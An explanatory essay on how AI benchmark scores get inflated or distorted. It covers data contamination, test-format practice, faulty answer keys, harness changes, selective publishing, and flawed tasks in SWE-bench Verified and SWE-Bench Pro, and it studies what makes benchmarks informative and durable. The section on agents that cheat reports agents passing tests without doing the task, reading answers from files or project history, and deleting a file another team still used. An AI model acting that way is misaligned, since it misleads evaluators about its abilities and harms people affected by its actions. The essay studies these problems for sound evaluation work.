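Developers train models on much of the public web, which contains many benchmark questions along with their answers. One way to detect this contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new school math problems, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k.

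Lower scores on GSM1k could also mean that its problems were harder than GSM8K's, so the researchers compared their difficulty in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained only on text from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets.

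The most affected models did 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

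The frontier models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen some of the answers. Mistral Large fits this explanation, since it was the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The ceiling may also keep the gap small, because a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from having seen them. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

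Training on reworded test questions can also raise a model's score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest. They counted a training example as a duplicate if it posed the same task as a test item, posed a more general one, or contained the key idea for solving it. By this standard, the data contained duplicates of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

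The 100% and 76% figures are less reliable than they look. A language model judged at least 100 candidates for each item, and one false positive was enough to count the item as duplicated. If only 1.4% of candidates produced false positives, 76% of the items would count as duplicated even if none were. In a manual check, the first model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs, though a second model then reviewed the pairs it had accepted. A safer figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate. For MBPP, "contamination" is also a debatable word. One of its exercises, flattening a nested list, is likely to appear in any collection of programming lessons.

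Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model hadn't seen in any form. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated for natural data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles didn't improve, so they call the effect shallow generalisation.

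That related test is a weak check because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, barely above guessing, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The model also learned from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught it more than the questions did. The search of Olmo 3's actual training data found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how much a small amount of contamination could raise scores, but not that Olmo 3's published scores were too high by that amount.

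Contamination of this kind would usually look gradual, because copies and discussions of a benchmark accumulate online and each new model trains on more of them. But an accident can make scores jump. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

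### Practising for the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without using the test's own questions, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, but they show that it can make models hard to compare.

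They tested 56 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is training compute, and *c* is the point where scores begin to rise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. They chose that date because developers began reporting such preparation around then.

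Then they gave every model the same preparation and tested them all again. The preparation was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
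| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. When the researchers prepared only the older models, the gain was about as large as the newer models' original lead.

The question format explains most of the lead on the multiple-choice tests. ARC and HellaSwag normally don't list the options for the model. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, the gap was 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and on MMLU it shrank to 0.8. The newer models were better at choosing among lettered options but had no noticeable advantage in knowledge.

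The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. A model that has studied 600,000 worked problems may really be better at school mathematics, so the newer models' lead could have been a real difference in skill that was easy to remove with training. The study also compares models at equal compute, so it doesn't count improvement that came from using more compute. It doesn't cover the largest commercial models or the later reasoning models.

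Preparation also changed how much training compute models seemed to need before abilities emerged. Without it, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed only 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 1/23 as much. A linear fit to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Switching to the Brier score hadn't removed the threshold, which is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU's threshold remains under a smooth metric. At least part of the threshold seems to come from models learning to handle the test's format.

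On a graph of scores over time, preparing models for a benchmark's format would appear as a step. A developer that starts doing this gains several points in one release, then little more once its models have learned the format. If developers start at different times, their average score rises more gradually.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in a benchmark mostly lower scores. In the re-examination of MMLU by Gema, Leang and colleagues, about 6.5% of the questions were faulty. Suppose that each of these had a wrong option marked as correct, and that a model picks at random among the wrong options when it doesn't know the answer. If *e* is the share of faulty questions and *p* is the model's true accuracy, then

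score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)/3

A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 48%, one with 90% would score 84%, and one with 100% would score 93.5%. Every 10 points of true accuracy add about 9 points to the score, so the errors hardly distort the trend until models answer all the sound questions correctly. After that, the score stops rising even if models keep improving.

Correcting all the errors in the benchmark's answer key would immediately raise a perfect model's score from 93.5% to 100%, even though the model had not changed.

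### Tools, attempts and budgets

Epoch AI runs its own tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software through which models work on the tasks, along with the token limits, and retested important models. The same models did significantly better. Epoch now leaves the earlier results off its default graph. Combining the two sets of results would have shown a jump in February without any new model.

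Some changes in test conditions matter less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and would have shifted GPT-5 Mini's by 0.1 points.

The number of attempts can matter a great deal. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

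1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it will solve about 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts. But if it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score after five attempts is still 30%. Real results lie in between. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually all succeeded or all failed, so extra attempts would raise the score on those tasks much less than if attempts were independent.

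Larger budgets can raise scores gradually, if a developer spends a little more on each release, or suddenly, if it does one very expensive run, as with the o3 preview on ARC-AGI. A tester can find out how much the new test conditions contributed by running an older model under them.

### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

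Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will typically be about 20 points too high. In practice some versions are better than others, so it is sensible to choose the one with the highest rating. But that rating is still partly luck, and the company would need a new round of votes to rate the version fairly.

This effect is a one-time increase. In this example, testing 27 versions instead of one adds about 20 points, but doubling that to 54 adds only about 3 more. If every company always tested the same number of versions, all the ratings would be too high, but the trend would stay the same.

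Leaving out whole benchmarks is harder to judge. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic omitted a benchmark called MMMU-Pro because it couldn't resolve concerns about contamination. That is a good reason, but when a developer doesn't explain an omission, outsiders can't tell whether the test was contaminated or the score was disappointing.

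### Agents that cheat

An AI agent that can run commands may find a way to pass a test without doing the task. The US standards agency NIST warns that cheating is already becoming a problem for people who test agents, and could get worse if more capable models find new ways to do it.

Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 tou test 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Some recent models cheated in about 1% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the worst model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test counts other behavior as cheating besides tampering with a score. For example, one agent that was asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

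These rates give only a rough sense of how much cheating could raise benchmark scores. They don't show how much it has raised them, because the scenarios differ from benchmark tasks and many testers look for cheats. If an agent cheats in 8% of runs, always on tasks it would have failed, and nobody notices, its score is 8 points too high. If it cheats in 1% of runs, its score is 1 point too high.

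Cheating can raise a score very suddenly, because a trick that works on one task often works on all of them. In SWE-bench, each project comes with a history of past changes, which can include the human-written fix that the model is supposed to work out itself. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the problem report and blocks internet access. Without such precautions, a model that looked there for the fixes could go from solving half the tasks to nearly all of them.

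Scores can also hide progress when a newer model cheats less. If one model solves 50% of tasks properly and another 10% by cheating, and its successor solves 60% properly and never cheats, both score 60%.

### SWE-bench Verified

Several of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks that no model could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three per task, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. The same GPT-4o model solved 33% of the new set, about twice its score on the original. The table shows some of the leading scores that model developers reported.

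| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 49% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

Scores rose steeply, slowed down at about 80%, and then jumped by 13 points.

In February 2026, during the slowdown, OpenAI published the audit that found serious flaws in 82 tasks. At least six engineers had checked each one. In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. In another 26, they checked for things that weren't in the task description. One of these descriptions covers a single fault in a mathematics program, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three, so a model that did exactly what it was asked would fail. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

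These 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the other 362 may also include flawed tasks, such as ones whose tests are too easy to pass.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. The models it questioned were versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, needed only the ID number of a task about usernames to give details of the problem and the exact change that had fixed it. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many of the 500 tasks the models remembered, so its test can't show how many points they gained from memory.

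A model can pass a faulty test by using information about the project's history. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting, and decided to add it because hidden tests might check for it. Another model might write an equally good repair without the setting and fail.

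OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found flaws in 82 tasks, so even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 others, it must also have passed at least 52 of the flawed ones. Either many of the flawed tasks were merely very difficult, and a good enough programmer could use the rest of the code to guess what the tests required, or the model had memorized something about them.

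Anthropic tested the second explanation. It had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory, then recalculated the scores without solutions above a cutoff. According to *Section 6*, the improvement over earlier models remained however strict the cutoff was. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't simply copying repairs. It is weaker evidence about cases like `edit_only`, where a model remembers one useful fact and writes the rest itself, because the resulting code may look like any competent programmer's.

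The jump from 80.9% to 93.9% therefore probably reflects both real improvement and an unknown amount of guessing and remembering what the tests required. The slowdown before it is just as hard to interpret, because the flawed tasks may have held scores near 80% no matter how fast models were improving.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part contains 731 tasks, and scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one example from The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

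The best model's score of 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks, is higher than it could get from the sound tasks alone. Reviewers using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, and human engineers found 249, which leaves 482. The model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, but the reviewers put only about 30 tasks in that group by the first count and 69 by the second. At least 26 passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, must have come from tasks with other faults, such as missing or misleading instructions.

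Some of these passes may have come from memory. In February, OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other good benchmarks, and also mentions possible memorisation. If memorisation explains the whole difference, it added the equivalent of one or two months of progress, far less than the rise over those eight months.

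### Do the gains survive fresh tests?

Defenders of benchmarks reply that models usually keep most of their gains on newly written questions. The GSM1k results support this. Scores fell by at most 8% on the new problems, and the best models showed no clear drop. Akhtar and colleagues also found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, as we would expect if most gains were real, but they studied only four private benchmarks.

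Questions about future events are a stricter test, because no training data can contain the answers. In the forecasting contest that Wilson described, the best AI systems still improved from 20 points behind the professionals to almost level with them in little over a year. Likewise, a model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. These results show that AI systems have made large real gains, but not how much of the rise on a particular benchmark was real.

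New questions also can't detect every distortion. GSM1k copies the style and difficulty of GSM8K as closely as possible, so it is good at detecting memorised answers but poor at detecting practice. Olmo 3's 20-point gain on MuSR extended fully to questions it had never seen, so the model would probably also have done well on new MuSR questions written to check for contamination. Practice seems to matter, because in the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the apparent progress in scores for a given amount of compute since November 2023 was only about a sixth as large after equal preparation. To detect inflation from practice, testers need new questions in a different format, or tasks that nobody designed as a test.

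The speed-up since 2024 is harder to explain by score inflation. A constant amount of inflation raises every score but doesn't change the rate of progress, so the inflation would have to keep growing. If the apparent rate had doubled only because of inflation, then after two years scores would be too high by a year of progress at the new rate. A gap that large should be easy to find with fresh tests. The GSM1k results show no such gap for frontier models, but they date from mid-2024, before most of the speed-up.

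## Which benchmarks are most informative, and how are they made to last?

Even a benchmark with sound questions and no leaked answers may be a poor guide to anything beyond itself. One way to judge it is to see whether its scores predict how models do on other tasks, and Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's time horizons. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line between the log-odds of the scores and the logarithm of the horizons. They judged the predictions for models left out of the fit by

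R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

This is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as good as giving every model the average horizon, and negative if they are worse.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| All 38 benchmarks on one scale | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | negative |
| LiveBench | negative |

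The other 20 benchmarks each had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few to test. Even FrontierMath had only about ten in common with it. Six individual benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but none of them had more than 13 models.

With ten models, about four are left for the test. Suppose their true horizons are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. If every prediction is off by half a doubling, R² is 0.8. If one of them is off by two and a half doublings instead, R² falls to −0.4. Models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash could have caused a large error like this on SWE-bench Verified, since the first did better on it than its general ability would predict and the second did worse. SWE-bench Verified's negative R² is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark is useless for forecasting.

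High correlations can mislead too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark with a few scores spread over a long period will correlate with nearly everything. The safest conclusion is that a combined scale predicts better than a typical single benchmark. Yet GPQA Diamond, which contains no programming, predicted horizons on software tasks fairly well.

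### Why unrelated tests agree

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. Squaring these figures shows that one ranking accounts for about 62% of the variation in another when the tests are of the same kind, and about 46% when they are of different kinds. Someone who already has a model's mathematics score would therefore learn only somewhat more from a programming test than from a second mathematics test.

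In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for the structure behind this agreement. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The first weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it amounts to a measure of general ability. The second sum, "Claudiness", favours agent tasks over vision and mathematics, and it captured barely more variation than random data would produce. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

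Burnham filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models, which could make the data look more one-dimensional than they are. Earlier studies disagreed on the number of dimensions. One found a single general factor and another found three, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs very different tasks, so a model that improves at one improves at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Existing scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for choosing benchmarks because, in a contingent world, good scores on popular tests would poorly predict performance on tasks developers had neglected. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence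 for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A narrower index may be more useful for questions about one field. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI from mathematics or software engineering benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude scored above their general ECI in software and below it in mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within one point of the general one, a gap equal to less than a month of progress at the recent rate.

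### From test scores to real work

A benchmark may predict other scores well but have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. The paper distinguishes between the phenomenon researchers are interested in, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number.

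A model can fail a GSM8K problem by misreading the story or making an arithmetic mistake, even if its reasoning is sound. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs, and letting the model answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate. They also note that AIME problems use convenient numbers because contestants can't use calculators, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

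About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% with error margins or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between reviewers was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies and research organisations published themselves.

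SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports, but Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether those projects would accept the repairs that pass the benchmark. Four maintainers, who decide on changes to a project, reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models and 47 human repairs that their projects had accepted. The maintainers were not told which were which.

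The maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs, which shows how subjective these decisions are. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

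GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar automatic scores, passing the tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, but GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality. It is less clear whether the benchmark exaggerates the speed of progress. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the record-setting models, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way.

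METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. Some maintainers may also have recognised the repairs written by humans, which would make the AI models look worse. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the AI company Cognition, gives credit only for code changes that a maintainer would accept. The best model scored 46% on its 132 tasks in October 2026, six months after a model had passed 90% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard explains only part of the gap. A language model also does some of the grading, so how realistic the score is depends on how accurate that grading is.

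### How hard should a new benchmark be?

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend designing a new benchmark so that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. They regard one that starts at 80% as already dead. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good.

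Low initial scores leave room for progress, but a benchmark is of little use until models begin to succeed. If the best model can solve 0.1% of questions of a certain kind, it has a 74% chance of scoring zero on a set of 300. Low initial scores also don't guarantee that a benchmark will last. Every model that Scale AI tested on Humanity's Last Exam scored under 10%, but 21 months later Artificial Analysis dropped the exam from its main index.

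Designers can also spread the difficulty widely. Epoch AI describes FrontierMath as running from undergraduate problems to research mathematics. A wider spread lowers the slope, so the benchmark lasts longer but measures ability less precisely. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 100-item benchmark on which a model scores 50% has a standard error of about two months of progress if its slope is 2, and about two weeks if its slope is 8. The benchmark with a slope of 2 would need 16 times as many items to be as precise as the one with a slope of 8.

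Artificial Analysis (2026) made different choices for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, launched in October. The table lists the index's nine parts.

| Part | Weight | Items | Private | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 15% | 91 | yes | rating of 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | yes | 78% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | no | 33% |
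| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 15% | 132 | yes | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | no | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 15% | 70 | no | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | yes | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | yes | 48 on its own scale |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | no | 68% |

None of the percentages is close to El Filali and Bedar's range. That makes sense for an index that ranks currently available models, because scores in the middle of the scale separate models best. It also means several of the index's parts will probably need replacing soon. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for following ability over time.

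The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the benchmark's 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap is 4.4 questions either way. Removing the easy questions made the gap look larger in percentage terms and saved money on testing, but it gave no new evidence about which model is better.

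### Enough items and partial credit

HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra 68% to 64% overall. Both score 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole difference comes from knowledge, where they score 58% and 50%. Designers can provide this kind of detail with little extra work by reporting the parts of a test separately.

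The overall gap of four points is 1.9 standard errors by the usual formula, which treats the two scores as independent. That is just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The same gap between the first two models on FrontierCode's 132 tasks is only 0.7 standard errors. Running each task three times, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt, but it can't make up for having few tasks.

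A benchmark with more tasks costs more to write and run. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting costs an average of $10.04 per task on the index, so running it on 1,000 tasks at that price would cost about $10,000. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task and scores 55 on the index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5.

Partial credit shows progress earlier than all-or-nothing scoring, although a partly finished task may be worthless to a user. Partial credit also requires someone to decide how much each step is worth. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks used metrics with partial credit for at least some of their scoring, and under 1% used only such metrics. Most of the Intelligence Index is scored more strictly. In GDP.pdf, an answer has to meet every criterion, and in FrontierCode, one serious fault reduces the score to zero.

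AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into ratings. The ratings have no maximum, so a better model can always score higher. But they only measure how models compare with one another, so you can't tell from a 100-point lead whether either model's work would satisfy an employer.

### Hidden questions, new questions and retirement

Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index, a majority for the first time. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Researchers found many of the faults in MMLU and SWE-bench Verified because those benchmarks were public. One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions, as Artificial Analysis did with AA-Omniscience. It adjusted the sample so that models get similar results on the public and private sets.

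Replacing questions keeps a test useful for longer but can break the comparison with earlier scores. For the original Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs describes removing questions that models could answer by searching the web and replacing some of them from a reserve. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version. Testing the same models on both versions is the simplest way to avoid mistaking such a change for a rise or fall in ability.

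A combined scale can include new benchmarks without being rebuilt, as long as some models have scores on both old and new ones. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI added 13 benchmarks to its collection in mid-2026, seven of which are used in the ECI. Epoch AI also recently added MirrorCode to its testing, which gives a model weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. The best score was 56%, but few testers could afford to run many such tasks.

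Benchmarks eventually have to be retired. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores only after finding that many of the tasks were faulty and that some had appeared in models' training data. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, set a rule in advance. It held back a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%. Such a rule prevents developers or testers from dropping a benchmark just when its results become inconvenient, but 80% may be the wrong threshold if the highest achievable score turns out to be 84%.

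Retiring tests also changes rankings. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index to 12 in version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer hadn't released the parameters yet. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind the leader. If the 3-point and 12-point gaps involve the same models, the change of tests alone quadrupled the gap.

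### Problems that nobody has solved

Models can't memorise the answers to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began as a pilot set of 14 such problems from research mathematics and had grown to 50 by July 2026. Each comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry. A computer can check a candidate quickly, but no known search method could have found one.

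Mathematicians proposed the problems because they wanted the answers, not because current models failed to solve them. This avoids much of the selection effect that makes ordinary benchmarks hard to interpret. However, a program must be able to check the solutions, which biases the problems towards number theory, combinatorics and other areas where a solution can be a concrete object. This requirement excludes most mathematics that builds new theories.

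Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore publishes no percentage scores, and the set can't rank models released at different times. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the set instead provides a denominator. Spectacular results in mathematics make the news, but without a fixed list of problems nobody can tell how often AI fails. Four grades of importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", help readers judge each success.

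The highest achievable score is unknown here too. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems (5 to 20) can't be solved in the required form. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Epoch AI dropped two problems because their programs might not recognise a correct solution. It also dropped the problem described in its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* after deciding that it wasn't important enough to include.

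Even a correct solution may be hard to score. People working with AI found the polynomial of degree 23 in August 2026, and one of them thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI first counted this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was essential to solving but didn't solve alone.

### What a saturated benchmark can still show

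In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce certain results. In December 2025, its makers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95%. The same model had scored 42% with their own harness. Switching to Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, raised the score to 78%, and correcting grading errors raised it to 95%. A graph of record scores would have shown a sudden jump even though the model was the same.

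Many of the grading errors had gone unnoticed while the best agents scored about 20%, because few attempts got far enough to reveal them. Some agents found valid methods that the makers hadn't expected, and the grading program marked them wrong. The advice to start near zero therefore has a drawback, because designers have little chance to find their mistakes in a benchmark that every model fails.

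In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the records of successful and failed attempts for further problems. They found 15 errors in the tasks, and 20 tasks that agents could solve with a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that came with the code. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent then solved all 39, and several others missed only one, so shortcuts can't have been the main reason for the high scores.

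They also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had left out, such as physics, engineering and economics. Two agents solved all of them, which suggests that the ability carries over to other subjects. With so few tasks, though, even a perfect score has a 95% interval that reaches down to 83%.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. When the researchers ran five agents five more times each, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but estimated their own chance of being right at only 32% on average. Their stated confidence identified wrong answers no better than chance. That result would be more useful than another point of accuracy to an organisation that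 wanted people to check only the doubtful cases.

Stricter scoring can also leave more room for improvement on a nearly saturated test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar questions. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across four attempts within a group. Much of that drop comes from requiring four successes, since a model that is right 97% of the time would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time if its errors were independent. The stricter score is still more relevant to someone who needs a long series of correct answers.

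Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an AI agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five of the researchers worked on 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with one did. But the researchers were testing their own hypothesis on themselves, all five had training in data science, and the experiment measured speed without checking that every final answer was right.
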